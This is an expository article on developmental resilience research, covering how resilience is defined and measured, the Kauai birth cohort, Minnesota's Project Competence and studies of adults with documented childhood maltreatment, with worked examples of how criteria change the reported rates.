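# Resilience research: children who develop well despite an adverse upbringing

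## What resilience means and how it is measured

Resilience research is the part of developmental psychology that studies why many children who grow up in adversity become well-adjusted adults. Adversity means conditions or events that threaten normal development, such as poverty, abuse, neglect or a parent's mental illness. The field grew out of research on mental illness around 1970. Its founders included the psychologist Norman Garmezy in Minnesota, the psychiatrist Michael Rutter in London and Emmy Werner, who followed children in Hawaii. They had set out to find the causes of disorder, but they kept meeting children who had not developed the disorder they expected.

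Early in his career, Garmezy studied adults with schizophrenia, who seemed to him to fall into two very different groups. He told Masten (1995), in the oral history interview *Norman Garmezy*, that some patients had married, held steady jobs and finished high school before their breakdown, and that they recovered if the hospital simply let them rest. Others stayed for some 13 years, and little that anyone tried could help them. The difference seemed to lie in their lives before the illness, so he began to study children. Children of mothers with schizophrenia were an obvious group to watch, and many of them thrived. *The Construct of Resilience* (Luthar, Cicchetti and Becker, 2000) says that finding was crucial in making childhood resilience a topic of its own.

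Researchers studied children at raised risk of serious mental disorders partly to save money. These disorders are uncommon, and Masten (2025) explains in *Ordinary Magic* that following a whole population of children to see who fell ill would have been too expensive. Researchers instead chose relatives of patients, children who had lived through war or maltreatment, and children born early or into poverty. Public health researchers usually asked who gets sick and why, but a few investigators began to ask who stays well, and how. Early writers called the children who did well "invulnerable". Researchers have since dropped the word because a child who copes at ten may falter at fifteen, and because it made the children sound exceptional. Masten uses the phrase "ordinary magic" for her thesis that resilience comes mostly from common human capacities and relationships.

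### Two judgments

Researchers infer resilience from two judgments, that a person has faced a serious threat to development and that the person is doing adequately well. A successful child from a safe and comfortable home does not count as resilient, even if she could cope with adversity, because she has not yet been tested. Masten now prefers a broader definition, in which resilience is the capacity of a dynamic system to adapt to challenges that threaten its function, survival or development. This definition includes untested capacity and applies to families and immune systems as well as children. To measure how children turn out, researchers still rely on the two judgments. They must choose a criterion for each, and they have never settled on one set. *Resilience in development* (Masten, Tyrell and Cicchetti, 2023) still found notable differences in how investigators define and measure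 resilience.

A risk factor is any measured characteristic or condition that is associated with a higher probability of a bad outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome. For example, a mother's lack of schooling is a risk factor for many childhood problems, but the harm may come from the low pay, bad housing and poor food that go with it.

This makes it hard to say what any given child has been through. Luthar and her co-authors cite a study of children whose mothers were addicted to cocaine or opioids, in which 65% of the children had a major psychiatric disorder. The other 35% were not necessarily resilient, because some may have had a devoted grandmother in the house, or a mother who functioned unusually well, and so may never have faced the threat that the word implies. Cicchetti and Garmezy (1993), in *Prospects and promises in the study of resilience*, raise the same worry about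 children of depressed mothers. If the depression was a passing reaction to events and the care stayed good, the child was at low risk all along. Luthar and colleagues reply, fairly, that finding influences like the grandmother is the purpose of the research. Once a group is known to have high odds of trouble, it is worth learning what sets its healthy members apart. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't establish how many of the 35% overcame adversity.

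Risk factors also come in clusters. Divorce, for instance, often follows years of quarrelling and brings lost income, a new home and a new school. Researchers therefore measure cumulative risk, the number of risk factors a child has been exposed to. Average outcomes usually worsen step by step as this number rises, a pattern called a dose-response relation. *The Anatomy of Resilience*, a magazine article in Psychotherapy Networker, reports a more abrupt early result from 1979, when Rutter found that children with one of his six risk factors fared as well as other children, while those with four were ten times as likely to become severely disturbed.

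Counts of risk factors predict well, but they ignore differences between the risks. A violent father and an unemployed one add the same amount to the score. Yet *Resilience in Development and Psychopathology* (Masten, Lucke and colleagues, 2021) reports that exposure to extreme personal violence is associated with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

Judging whether a child is doing adequately is harder still. Clinicians have tended to look for the absence of mental disorder, which made sense in a field that began with the study of schizophrenia. Developmental psychologists more often use developmental tasks, the things a society expects of people at a given age: talking and forming attachments in infancy, learning to read and getting along with other children at school, obeying the law and making close friends in adolescence, and work and a stable relationship in early adulthood. Masten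 remarks that few ordinary adults, if asked why they thought someone's life was going well, would answer that the person was not mentally ill. Other researchers also want to include inner well-being, since a teenager can earn good grades and be miserable.

The measured rate of resilience depends heavily on the criterion used. Among maltreated children in one study that Luthar and colleagues discuss, almost two thirds were resilient by academic criteria and only 21% by social ones. Among children of addicted mothers, about a third qualify if resilience means having no major psychiatric disorder, but more than 60% do if it means having avoided serious conduct problems by mid-adolescence. Luthar and her co-authors propose matching the standard to the severity of the threat, so that near-average functioning is enough after a catastrophe, while milder risks call for something better than average.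 That is sensible, but it means that two studies can report very different rates of resilience from the same findings about the same children.

Some investigators have tried to measure resilience directly by questionnaire instead of inferring it. The Child and Youth Resilience Measure, used in many countries, asks young people to rate statements such as "I feel I belong at my school". Masten and colleagues (2021) point out that such scales usually record factors associated with resilience. A high score may mean that a child has good resources, but it can't show whether she has faced adversity or how she fared afterwards.

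### Promotive and protective factors

After sorting children by how they are doing, researchers look for what the successful ones had. They distinguish promotive factors from protective ones, a difference that matters for policy. A promotive factor is associated with about the same improvement in outcomes at every level of risk, while a protective factor, in the strict sense, helps more when risk is high.

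In this example, which uses invented numbers, the factor is a close tie to a grandparent and the outcome is the share of children who develop serious behaviour problems.

| | Low-risk children, without and with the tie | High-risk children, without and with the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Promotive | 20% and 10% | 60% and 50% |
| Protective | 20% and 10% | 60% and 30% |

If the tie to a grandparent is promotive, it spares ten children in every hundred a poor outcome, whatever their level of risk. If it is protective, it spares ten in a hundred low-risk children and thirty in a hundred high-risk ones. In statistical terms, a promotive factor has a main effect, while a protective factor interacts with risk. A programme with limited money should go to high-risk children first if the tie is protective, but it does as much good at any level of risk if the tie is only promotive.

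Whether a factor counts as promotive or protective depends on whether its effects are compared as differences or as ratios. Researchers compare differences when they draw a promotive factor as two parallel lines on a graph. A fall from 60% to 30% is a larger difference than a fall from 20% to 10%, but both halve the rate. Measured as ratios, the "protective" grandparent is therefore equally effective at every level of risk, and the "promotive" one becomes less effective as risk rises. Differences are more useful for estimating how many children a programme would help, but readers have to check which measure a study uses.

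A study also needs to include low-risk children to show whether a factor helps children in general or mainly those at risk. A researcher who follows only poor families and finds that a factor reduces the rate of problems from 60% to 50% cannot know whether it would also help well-off children.

Real factors can be messier than either row of the table. *Protective Factors for Antisocial Behavior in Youth*, *Protective Factors for Antisocial Behavior in Youth*

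A review that pools earlier studies describes a dispute over whether a protective factor is anything more than the opposite end of a risk factor. For example, poor grades predict offending and high grades predict its absence, but both findings come from the same variable. A factor's effect can also reverse from one group of children to another. *Examination of promotive and protective effects on early adolescent prosocial behavior* describes research on children aged 18 months to 8 years, in which structured parenting protected those whose biological families had a heavy history of mental illness but was associated with more behaviour problems in children without that history.

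Many authors use "protective" loosely for anything that separates the children who did well from those who did not, as Werner and her colleague Ruth Smith did in their study of children on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Strictly protective effects have been hard to find. Masten's 2001 essay *Ordinary Magic* reported that studies seldom found significant interactions and that the results were inconsistent. Luthar and her co-authors put typical effect sizes at 2 to 5% for interactions, compared with as much as 10 to 20% for main effects. The best-supported exception in Masten's essay was intellectual ability, which seemed to matter most for keeping badly disadvantaged children out of antisocial behaviour. In older studies, "protective" is therefore best read as "promotive" unless the author shows otherwise.

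### Four pathways

Masten also describes four courses that resilience can take over time. Some children have ups and downs but keep functioning within the normal range, through a single shock or through years of poverty or violence at home. Others do well until something overwhelms them, then break down and recover over weeks or years. On the third path, which Masten calls normalization, children function poorly from the start because their conditions are so bad, and improve once the conditions do. Her main example is children adopted from Romanian orphanages by families abroad. The fourth path is growth after trauma, where a person ends up functioning better than before. Most of the evidence for it comes from adults.

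The date of the measurement therefore matters. A researcher who visits a year after a disaster may classify a child as harmed who will be doing well by the third year. A child assessed while still in an orphanage appears to lack resilience when the problem is the orphanage. A single measurement can also make a child look resilient if it is taken before problems begin. Only repeated measurement of the same people can distinguish these paths.

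### What each kind of study can show

A birth cohort is a group of people born in one place during one period, whom researchers follow as they grow up. Because researchers enrol everyone before anyone knows how the children will turn out, a cohort is the best design for estimating how many children exposed to adversity do well and for establishing the order of events. It avoids the bias of studies that start with adults in clinics or prisons, which leave out the people who did well. A cohort loses some of this advantage if many families drop out.

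A cohort study alone cannot show why some children did better. The main obstacle is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Masten gives the example of competent parents, who may have fewer family crises, choose safer neighbourhoods and be more likely to hire a tutor. If a study finds that tutored children stay out of trouble, the tutoring may have helped, or the difference may be due entirely to the parents. Genes that parents pass on are another possible confounder. Children can also influence their parents. In one study Masten describes, children's competence predicted later changes in the quality of the parenting they received.

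A matched comparison removes part of the problem by pairing each child who had a tutor with one who did not but who is similar in family income, neighbourhood, test scores and whatever else the study recorded. Any remaining difference between the groups cannot come from these factors, but it can still come from something nobody measured, such as how much the parents care about school.

A randomized trial selects at random which children or families receive help. If the trial is large enough, the groups will be alike on average in every respect, measured or not, so the programme caused any later difference that is too large to be luck. Masten's essay cites a trial by Marion Forgatch and David DeGarmo of a programme to support parenting after divorce. Parenting improved, and the children appeared to do better as a result, which is much stronger evidence that parenting matters than any correlation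 between good parents and thriving children. Trials can also reveal help that observers of adversity tend to miss, such as when a parent prevents a crisis and there is none to study.

Researchers may not assign children to abuse, so nearly all trials test added support and provide little direct evidence about the harm abuse causes. Trials also test particular programmes on particular families, and a programme that fails may have been too weak to change what it targeted.

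Children facing adversity often lack the ordinary things that resilience may rest on, such as a healthy brain and a close relationship with a competent adult. For an abused child, the parent who should protect is the threat. Even if these conditions are common in general, they may be rare among the children who most need them, which would make the example of those who do well less reassuring. It is also unclear whether "good" development includes good values. The usual criteria are whether a young person studies, works, obeys the law and stays well, and someone could meet all of them while caring very little about other people.

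## The Kauai study of children followed from birth to midlife

In 1955, a team of paediatricians, psychologists, psychiatrists, public health workers and social workers began to follow every baby born that year on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, 698 in all. Emmy Werner and Ruth Smith, the psychologists who wrote up the results, were still reporting on the same people when they reached 40. According to Werner (1993), in *Risk, resilience, and recovery*, the team originally set out to document how every pregnancy in one community turned out and to measure the long-term effects of birth complications and poor rearing. The team began to study the children who did well despite a bad start as a separate subject only as the study went on.

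Kauai was then an island of sugar and pineapple plantations. Most of the children were of Japanese, Filipino or Hawaiian descent, and 54% grew up in poverty, with fathers who did unskilled or semi-skilled plantation work and mothers who had not finished high school. Even so, most of the cohort had an uneventful birth and a supportive home.

The team collected information at birth and at ages 1, 2, 10, 18, 32 and 40. Caregivers described the babies at age one, and paediatricians and psychologists examined the children independently at 20 months. In primary school, teachers and parents reported on the children, who also took reasoning and reading tests. At 18 they sat for interviews and filled in a personality inventory. For the adult follow-up, the researchers combined interviews or questionnaires with public records: criminal convictions, civil suits and divorces from the Hawaiian courts,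 treatment records from the state mental health department, and disability payments and educational benefits from the US Veterans Administration. The records are a useful check because people don't always report arrests in interviews.

### Who counted as high-risk

Werner classed 201 of the surviving children, about a third, as high-risk. By the age of two, they had faced four or more risk factors from a list that included poverty, moderate to severe stress around birth, chronic family discord, and a parent's alcoholism or mental illness. Her later article, *Resilience and Recovery*, adds a mother with less than eight grades of schooling to the list and gives the number of high-risk children as 210, but the discrepancy hardly affects the results.

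About two in three of these children developed serious learning or behaviour problems by age 10 and had mental health problems, a delinquency record or a teenage pregnancy by 18. The other 72, or 36% of the 201, reached 18 without any serious problem. They did well at school, managed their home and social lives, and wanted to take whatever opportunities came their way. Werner qualifies this with "as far as we could tell", because she relied on interviews in the last year of high school and on community records. She could therefore have counted a teenager as resilient who was quietly depressed and never saw a doctor.

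The Great Smoky Mountains Study, described in the review *Resilience following childhood adversity*, tracked mental health more closely and found a much lower figure. Researchers repeatedly assessed American children for psychiatric problems, including problems too mild for a diagnosis. Only about 12% of those who had been through several kinds of adversity had no such problem up to the age of 16. The gap between 36% and 12% suggests that the Kauai figure depends on counting only problems serious enough for others to notice. It doesn't measure how many cases Werner missed, because the two studies differ in their children and their adversities as well as their criteria.

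Even by Werner's criteria, most of the high-risk children on Kauai had serious problems by age 18. This is evidence against the view that children usually develop well despite hardship.

### From "one in three" to "most"

Werner's 1993 article counts the high-risk individuals who became competent and caring adults in two ways. In the text, she writes that one in three did so, counting only those who had no serious problems up to age 18. In the abstract, she writes that protective factors enabled most of them to do so, which also includes people who had been in trouble as teenagers and recovered in their twenties and thirties.

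To judge the adults, the researchers looked at six things:

- achievement at school or work
- the relationship with a spouse or partner
- relationships with children
- relationships with parents, in-laws and siblings
- relationships with peers
- overall satisfaction with life

Signs of failure included a criminal record, abuse of a spouse or child, unpaid child support, chronic substance abuse, and psychiatric or psychosomatic disorder. These standards cover how people treated their families but give much less information about their concern for people outside the family.

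The journalist Lucy Maddox interviewed a member of the cohort whose life fits the pattern of late recovery, and calls her Mirena in *Some kids have all the pluck* (Maddox, 2016). Mirena was one of seven children in a poor family. Her father drank, and she remembers her mother trying to kill him several times. She was already a mother when Ruth Smith interviewed her at 18, so by Werner's criteria she would have counted among the two thirds with problems. Decades later she was working at the school where she had boarded, and she had seven children with a man she had met there.

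The cohort had 28 teenage mothers. By age 32, 60% had continued their education after high school, and only two were out of work, both temporarily and both with preschool children. They were better off than at 18 in almost every respect except the stability of their marriages. According to UC Davis, Werner's university, 92% had adapted successfully by age 40 and 80% had married or remarried. Because the group was so small, each woman accounts for about four percentage points.

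Among the 103 juvenile delinquents in the study, three quarters of the males and 90% of the females were not arrested as adults. Those with only one or two juvenile offences were especially likely to stop offending. A small group committed most of the adult crimes. They had averaged four or more arrests as juveniles and started offending in their early teens, and both parents and teachers had considered them troublesome at age 10. Only one in four of those who stopped had grown up with a parent absent for long periods, whereas five in six of the persistent offenders had experienced such absences in their teens. Parents, grandparents or aunts had also been more active in rehabilitating those who stopped.

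Of the 70 people who had serious mental health problems in their teens, only a minority still needed services in their early thirties. The women did better than the men, who more often had trouble keeping a job, divorced, fell behind on child support or had a criminal record. Shy and unconfident teenagers had a better outlook than antisocial ones. The outlook was also worse for those who had suffered a serious birth trauma and had a parent with schizophrenia or chronic depression.

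These three groups come from the whole cohort, including children whom Werner had never classed as high-risk, so their recovery rates can't simply be added to the original 72. Other figures allow a rough estimate for the high-risk children. Werner reports that about 18% of the cohort had become troubled adults by 32, and that two thirds of these had been high-risk. *UC Davis' How Children Beat the Odds* gives the number of people she had tracked as 505, which means about 91 were troubled adults, some 61 of them from the high-risk group. The follow-up rates imply that she reached about 167 of the 201 high-risk children. On these figures, a little over a third of the high-risk group were in serious trouble at 32 and nearly two thirds were not, which fits the claim of "most". About 9% of everyone else were in trouble, so a high-risk child was about four times as likely to become a troubled adult.

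The improvement between 18 and 32 is also partly due to a change in the criteria. A single serious problem at any point in childhood or adolescence excluded a child from the resilient group. Adults counted as troubled only if they had at least two of four problems: a broken marriage, a criminal record, chronic mental health problems and a poor opinion of themselves. A man whose only problem was a criminal record was therefore not counted as troubled at 32, even though a delinquency record would have excluded him from the resilient group at 18. Many people on Kauai did recover, but the two figures cannot show exactly how many.

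The later results support the earlier ones. In *Journeys from Childhood to Midlife*, Werner and Smith (2001) report that most of the people they followed were successful and satisfied by 40, and that more women than men had overcome the odds. Most of the formerly troubled teenagers had stable marriages and jobs. Werner says that none of the original 72 was unemployed at 40, had been in trouble with the law or relied on social services. They also seem to have coped better with Hurricane Iniki, which struck the island in 1992. Psychotherapy Networker reports that it financially ruined fewer of them than of Kauai people from easier backgrounds.

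### Turning points in adult life

Werner traced the recoveries to opportunities that opened after high school. Community colleges and adult high schools offered remedial classes and let dropouts earn a high school equivalency certificate. The armed forces gave many delinquents a structured life, a trade and money for education, which most of them used. Both routes also took people away from the places where they had been poor.

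Marriage to a stable partner was another turning point, often a second marriage after a hasty first one had failed. Nearly half of the men and two thirds of the women who had mental health problems in their youth said their spouse had helped them most. Others joined a religious group that demanded active participation. One in five of the men and one in three of the women with early mental health problems had converted to a fundamentalist faith, most prominently the Jehovah's Witnesses. Werner found that most of the troubled teenagers for whom conversion was a turning point were children of alcoholics and had suffered abuse. For a few people, the turning point was surviving a serious illness or accident.

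Professional treatment played little part in these accounts. Psychotherapy had worked for only about 5% of the troubled individuals, and those it helped tended to be better educated and more introspective than the rest. Most of the group relied on medication for anxiety or depression, and ranked help from psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers well below advice from spouses, friends, relatives and ministers. This is weak evidence about whether therapy works, since people in distress often seek it when other help has failed. Also, only about a third of those with serious mental health problems had received any mental health care by young adulthood.

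The Kauai data cannot show how much opportunities such as college, the navy or marriage helped troubled young adults, because those who took them already differed from those who did not. They were more active and sociable, were better at reading and solving problems, and had had more positive exchanges with their caregivers in infancy. Some of them might have done well without college. The effect of marriage is even harder to judge, because someone whose life is already improving is more likely to attract a stable partner. The opportunities may well have helped, and the people who took them thought so.

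### Five clusters and a chain

Werner groups what the successful high-risk children had in common into five clusters:

1. A temperament that drew a warm response from a variety of people.
2. Skills and values that put their abilities to good use, including realistic plans for school and work, and regular chores.
3. Competent parents whose care fostered self-esteem.
4. Supportive adults outside the parental couple, such as grandparents, youth leaders and members of a church.
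5. Openings at major transitions, such as the move from school to work or from civilian to military life.

The children tended to have hobbies they were proud of, though they were not unusually gifted, and many looked after younger siblings. Most came from families with four or fewer children and were at least two years apart from the next sibling. Reading well by the fourth grade was one of the strongest predictors of a good adult life among the high-risk children, and poor reading accounted for more than half of the school failures at age 10.

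Werner linked these factors across ages using path analysis, a statistical method for estimating how measurements at one age relate to those at later ages. Active, sociable babies who slept and fed easily drew more positive responses from their mothers at age one and from other caregivers by age two. In middle childhood they could rely on more adults. Children who had warm exchanges with their parents were more independent at two and did better schoolwork at 10. Those who did well at school at 10 attracted more help in their teens and were more confident at 18 that their own actions could change their lives. At 32, men who had been more confident were less distressed, and women who had been more confident had more sources of emotional support.

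Difficult babies, by contrast, had somewhat more behaviour problems at 10, and those problems left them with fewer people to turn to as teenagers. Small early differences could grow because a likeable child receives more help, and the help makes her more capable. This would explain the wide gap between the resilient children and the rest even if the resilient children were born with no extraordinary gift.

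Parents' education was also part of this chain. Most of the immigrant parents had eight years of schooling or less, but each additional grade strengthened the link between a parent's competence and the child's. Better educated parents had healthier children who missed less school, and they gave more emotional support even when the family was poor. By adulthood, the parents' competence and the support in the childhood home were only modestly related to how people were doing. People's own abilities, self-esteem and temperament mattered more directly. According to Werner, though, early care had helped to produce those abilities, so the parents still mattered.

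As with the children of addicted mothers, it is doubtful that all the resilient children were badly reared. Werner judged risk by a family's circumstances, which are weak evidence of the care a child received. Few of the 72 were separated from their main caregiver for long in their first year, and all had a close bond with at least one person who accepted them. The Kauai results are therefore better evidence that children can do well when someone else makes up for a parent's failings than that they can do well without good care from anyone.

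Many of these factors were both promotive and protective by the strict definitions. Werner notes that they often helped children in more favourable homes too, but predicted good outcomes more strongly among children in adversity.

### Differences between men and women

Different factors predicted a good adult life for high-risk boys and high-risk girls. Werner reports the following contrasts.

| Stage | Better predictors for men | Better predictors for women |
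|---|---|---|
| Infancy | Mother's education, her positive exchanges with the child at age two, family stability | An engaging, sociable temperament at ages one and two |
| Middle childhood | Emotional support from the family, number of children in the family, number of adults outside the home whose company the child liked | Problem-solving skill at age 10, a mother who had finished high school and worked steadily |
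| Late adolescence | A teacher as mentor, regular chores | High self-esteem, a sense of control over one's life, realistic plans |

In Werner's summary, outside support mattered more for men and personal qualities mattered more for women. The example set by an educated, working mother doesn't fit this neatly, since it is an outside influence that mattered for girls. The article gives the direction of each difference but not its size, and the group of about 200 high-risk children included only around 100 of each sex, so some of these differences would probably disappear in a second cohort.

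### What success cost

At 32, all but two of the resilient group had done as well in education and work as the children from secure homes, and better than their high-risk peers. Both exceptions had depressed mothers. Despite this success, 55% of the men and 41% of the women reported stress-related health problems such as migraines and backaches. Many kept their distance from parents and siblings whose troubles still threatened to overwhelm them, and this detachment could spread to other relationships. Werner writes of "a certain aloofness". Some of the men were reluctant to commit to a partner, and some of the women wore themselves out trying to combine marriage, children and a career.

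Her 1993 article gives no matching percentages for the rest of the cohort, so it is impossible to tell whether 55% was high for men of that age on Kauai. By the age-40 follow-up, Werner reported that the resilient group had fewer chronic health problems than their peers of the same sex. Both findings could be true, because a backache need not be chronic, but together they leave it uncertain whether success harmed people's physical health. Self-reported aches are also a poor measure of how stress affects the body. The emotional distance is easier to accept as a drawback of success, since people described it themselves and it follows naturally from having to escape one's family.

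### How far the findings can carry

The resilient group had only 72 members, and Werner reached 88% of them, about 63 people, as adults. By age 40, 3.3% of the resilient group had died, compared with 4.4% of the troubled teenagers and 2.8% of the low-risk children. Werner describes the resilient group's mortality as significantly lower than that of their peers, but in a group of 72 the gap between 3.3% and 4.4% is less than one death. Large differences, such as the absence of any unemployment or trouble with the law, are more credible.

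Werner also picked out the protective factors after she knew how the children had turned out. This is less of a problem because the team recorded temperament and early care in infancy, before anyone could tell who would succeed. But a study with dozens of measures at several ages will find some differences between any two groups by chance, and a researcher who looks for differences afterwards can't easily tell which ones arose that way. Testing the same factors in other children helps to address this. Werner says that longitudinal studies elsewhere in the United States and in Australia, New Zealand and four European countries have replicated most of her findings, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the broad pattern. The replications give less support to the finer details, and they can't rule out a confounding factor that operates in all those places.

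The children may have produced some of the support that seemed to protect them. Sociable babies drew attention, capable pupils attracted teachers' interest, and many resilient young people left home after high school for places that suited them better. Werner cites Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney's theory that people's genes influence their surroundings through the home their parents provide, the reactions they provoke in others, and the settings they choose. If these effects explain much of what happened on Kauai, finding a mentor for a withdrawn and irritable boy may help him less than the correlations suggest. Werner called for twin and adoption studies to separate out the genetic contribution. She also pointed out that the children she studied had managed with informal help from family and friends rather than through programmes, so the study does not directly test any intervention.

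Losses to follow-up could make recovery look more common than it was. Werner found 90% of the teenage mothers but only 80% of the high-risk youths with delinquency or mental health records, and people whose lives have gone badly are often the hardest to find. If 60% of the youths she reached in the second group had recovered, and none of the missing had, the recovery rate for the whole group would be only 48%. This worst case is probably too pessimistic, since some people go missing because they have moved away and prospered. Problems in the resilient group may also have been missed, because many of its members had left Kauai and the court and mental health records covered people living in Hawaii. Those records might not show a divorce or conviction on the mainland.

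Finally, the study followed children born in one year on one island. Werner told Creamer, in *Some at-risk kids do OK .... Why?* (2006), that ethnic background had made no difference and that what mattered was whether a child had these buffers. But the whole cohort grew up in a place where relatives often lived close by, and came of age as hotels were starting to offer work outside the plantations. Decades later, Youth Today's *struggle in paradise* (2002) reported only 58,463 people in Kauai County, and the island had three high schools and a community college. A child in a large, poor city might have more colleges to choose from but no grandmother nearby. As Maddox points out, the Kauai children also largely stayed in their own homes, so we can learn little from them about children who grow up with no family.

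## Project Competence and how common resilience is

On Kauai, Werner mostly compared high-risk children who did well with those who did not. That comparison cannot show whether resilient children are unusual, because it leaves out children who do equally well in easier circumstances. Norman Garmezy and his students at the University of Minnesota included such children in Project Competence, a research programme whose main study followed 205 Minneapolis schoolchildren for 20 years. Ann Masten joined the project as a graduate student in 1976 and later ran it with the psychologist Auke Tellegen.

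The children were in third to sixth grade when the study began in 1977 and 1978. They attended two elementary schools that the team, the school superintendent and the principals had picked as representative of the city's public schools. The team did not select children for risk, but some had been through a great deal. The team had planned to measure the children only once, but soon realized they would learn more by following them, and went back after 7, 10 and 20 years. Masten and Jenifer Powell describe the design in a chapter of Luthar's *Resilience and Vulnerability* (2003).

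### How the team scored competence and adversity

The team defined competence as success in the developmental tasks of each age. For schoolchildren, they measured schoolwork, getting along with other children, and following rules at home, at school and in the community. They questioned parents, teachers, classmates and the children themselves, collected grades, and gave standardized tests. A child was doing adequately if she performed within or above the average range, so an ordinary pupil with a few friends and no record of trouble would meet the standard. As the children grew up, the team also measured work and romantic relationships.

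The Project Competence researchers first measured adversity with questionnaires about stressful events in the past year. Later they compiled everything they knew about each participant's life into a chart, and clinicians rated the severity of the adversity from 1 to 7, where 7 meant catastrophic.

The team also separated events that a child could not have brought about, such as a parent's death, from events connected with the child's own behaviour, such as expulsion from school. Without this distinction, a researcher could mistake the results of a teenager's problems for their causes. Most participants experienced more events connected with their own behaviour as they got older, but the increase was larger among those who were doing badly.

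### Three groups at the ten-year follow-up

In *Competence in the context of adversity* (1999), Masten, Hubbard and colleagues compared three groups of adolescents. The resilient group had experienced high adversity and was doing adequately in all three domains. The competent group was doing as well but had experienced little adversity. The maladaptive group had experienced adversity about as severe as the resilient group's but was doing badly. A fourth group, children who did badly despite low adversity, was too small to analyse.

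The resilient adolescents closely resembled the competent ones. Both groups had average or better IQ, parenting and psychological well-being, and the team could not statistically tell them apart by their resources and well-being. The maladaptive group was easy to distinguish, as its members had few such resources and were prone to negative emotions.

The team found nothing that the resilient adolescents had and the competent ones lacked, which suggests that resilience does not require a rare gift. The resilient adolescents seemed to have what successful children usually have, and to have kept it through hard times.

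Two features of the design make this result less surprising. IQ predicts schoolwork, which was one of the three criteria, so a group chosen partly for adequate grades will tend to have adequate IQs. The adolescents in the resilient group had also generally received good parenting. The comparison is therefore good evidence that children with competent parents can withstand severe adversity, but weak evidence about children whose adversity is poor parenting.

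The team was still following 90% of the participants when they were about 30. Masten, Burt and colleagues (2004), in *Resources and resilience in the transition to adulthood*, analysed the 173 with complete data and found that most people's standing had changed little since about age 20. Those who had been competent or resilient usually still were. IQ, parenting, and family income and status in childhood still predicted who was succeeding.

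A small group had changed from maladaptive to resilient. Masten and Tellegen (2012), in *Resilience in developmental psychopathology*, call such people late bloomers. They resemble the troubled teenagers on Kauai who recovered in their twenties. At around 20, they had been more inclined to plan for the future, more independent and better at coping than others who were doing badly, and had received more support from adults. The group is too small to tell which of these differences mattered most.

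In the follow-ups, children who broke rules in elementary school tended to fall behind in their schoolwork, which then seemed to contribute to later difficulties in several parts of life. Children who stopped misbehaving before leaving elementary school showed no lasting effects.

### From invulnerable children to ordinary magic

In a 2001 essay, Masten argued that resilience is common and that ordinary systems are behind it. These include a brain that can learn and solve problems, attachment to caregivers, the ability to control emotions and behaviour, and the motivation to master one's surroundings. If these systems are working, children develop well even in severe adversity. The most dangerous adversities are the ones that damage the systems. She was rejecting early press coverage that had presented resilient children as marvels. She quotes a Washington Post headline from 1976, "Trouble's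 a Bubble to Some Kids", and as late as 1995 a psychology journal titled a book review "Superkids of the Ghetto".

In the 2025 edition of her book, Masten keeps this thesis and calls the capabilities behind resilience "both ordinary and powerful". She allows for exceptional cases in which a child escapes through extraordinary talent or luck. She also reports that research on families, schools and communities has identified factors strikingly similar to those she found in children.

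Masten calls the factors that recur across studies the "short list". In a set of lecture slides, Masten gives ten:

- ordinary parents, who need not be perfect
- ties to other competent and caring adults
- good thinking, attention and problem-solving
- a positive view of oneself
- faith or a religious affiliation
- social attractiveness
- talents that the child or other people value
- socioeconomic advantages
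- effective schools
- effective communities

Most of these are promotive factors rather than strictly protective ones. Some may result from doing well as much as they cause it. For example, a child who succeeds at school has good reason to think well of herself.

Project Competence supports Masten's account of what resilience consists of. It is much less useful for estimating how common resilience is among maltreated children, because two ordinary schools will contain few of them. Researchers need a sample of children known to have been maltreated to make that estimate.

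### Adults with documented childhood abuse or neglect

The psychologist Cathy Spatz Widom used court records to identify children in substantiated cases of abuse and neglect from 1967 to 1971. She matched them with children of the same sex, age and race and roughly the same social class who had no record of abuse or neglect. Between 1989 and 1995, interviewers spoke with 1,196 of these people, by then young adults, for two hours each. Of these, 676 had been abused or neglected and 520 were controls.

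Court records have a large advantage over asking adults about their childhoods, since people forget or reinterpret what happened. Matching on social class also helps separate the effects of maltreatment from those of poverty. But the records include only cases that reached the authorities, which may be more severe than the rest, and some controls may have suffered unreported abuse.

McGloin and Widom (2001), in *Resilience among abused and neglected children grown up*, scored each person in eight domains:

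1. employment
2. homelessness
3. education
4. social activity
5. psychiatric disorder
6. substance abuse
7. official arrests
8. violence that the person admitted to

People counted as resilient if they succeeded in at least six areas of life. Only 22% of the abused and neglected group met this standard, and women met it more often than men.

McGloin and Widom's 22% describes only the maltreated group, so it cannot show how much maltreatment lowered the rate, since some people with uneventful childhoods also fail in three of the eight domains. The rule is also lenient in one respect, because a person who had an arrest record and admitted to violence could still count as resilient by succeeding in the other six domains. The 22% therefore includes some people who may have treated others badly.

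Other researchers who required success in several domains, or at more than one age, have estimated that 12% to 22% of maltreated people are resilient. Less demanding standards produce much higher figures. In one sample of adults who reported childhood maltreatment, 44.5% had been free of mental health problems in adult life. The review *How are we measuring resilience following childhood maltreatment* (2022) reports that most studies of maltreated children use less demanding standards, and criticizes how few of them look at more than one area of functioning.

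The rate also depends on age. *Predictors of Resilience in Abused and Neglected Children Grown-Up* (Dumont, Widom and Czaja, 2007) looked back at the same 676 people's adolescence and classed 48% as resilient. Some of them probably did get worse after leaving school. But the criteria also changed with age, as they did on Kauai, and adolescents have had less time to lose a job, become homeless or develop an addiction. A stable home was associated with resilience in adolescence but no longer in young adulthood, when a supportive partner mattered instead.

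### How the criterion changes the rate

Estimates of how common resilience is can vary widely just because studies require success in different numbers of domains. Suppose people have an 80% chance of succeeding in each of eight domains, independently of the others. About 17% (0.8⁸) would succeed in all eight, 34% in exactly seven and 29% in exactly six. About 80% would therefore count as resilient if the standard were at least six domains, but only 17% if it were all eight.

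The table repeats the calculation for people with a 55% chance in each domain, which happens to reproduce McGloin and Widom's 22%.

| Domains required | 80% chance in each domain | 55% chance in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 8 | 94% | 48% |
| At least 6 of 8 | 80% | 22% |
| At least 7 of 8 | 50% | 6% |
| All 8 | 17% | 1% |

A researcher could use the same facts to describe the second population as nearly half resilient or as hardly resilient at all. A 22% rate is also compatible with the typical person doing adequately in more than half of the domains, and most of the other 78% need not be failing in life as a whole.

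The pass mark also magnifies differences between groups. If members of a comparison group had a 65% chance of success in each domain instead of 55%, then 43% of them would succeed in at least six. A gap of ten percentage points in each domain would become a gap of about twenty in the rate of resilience.

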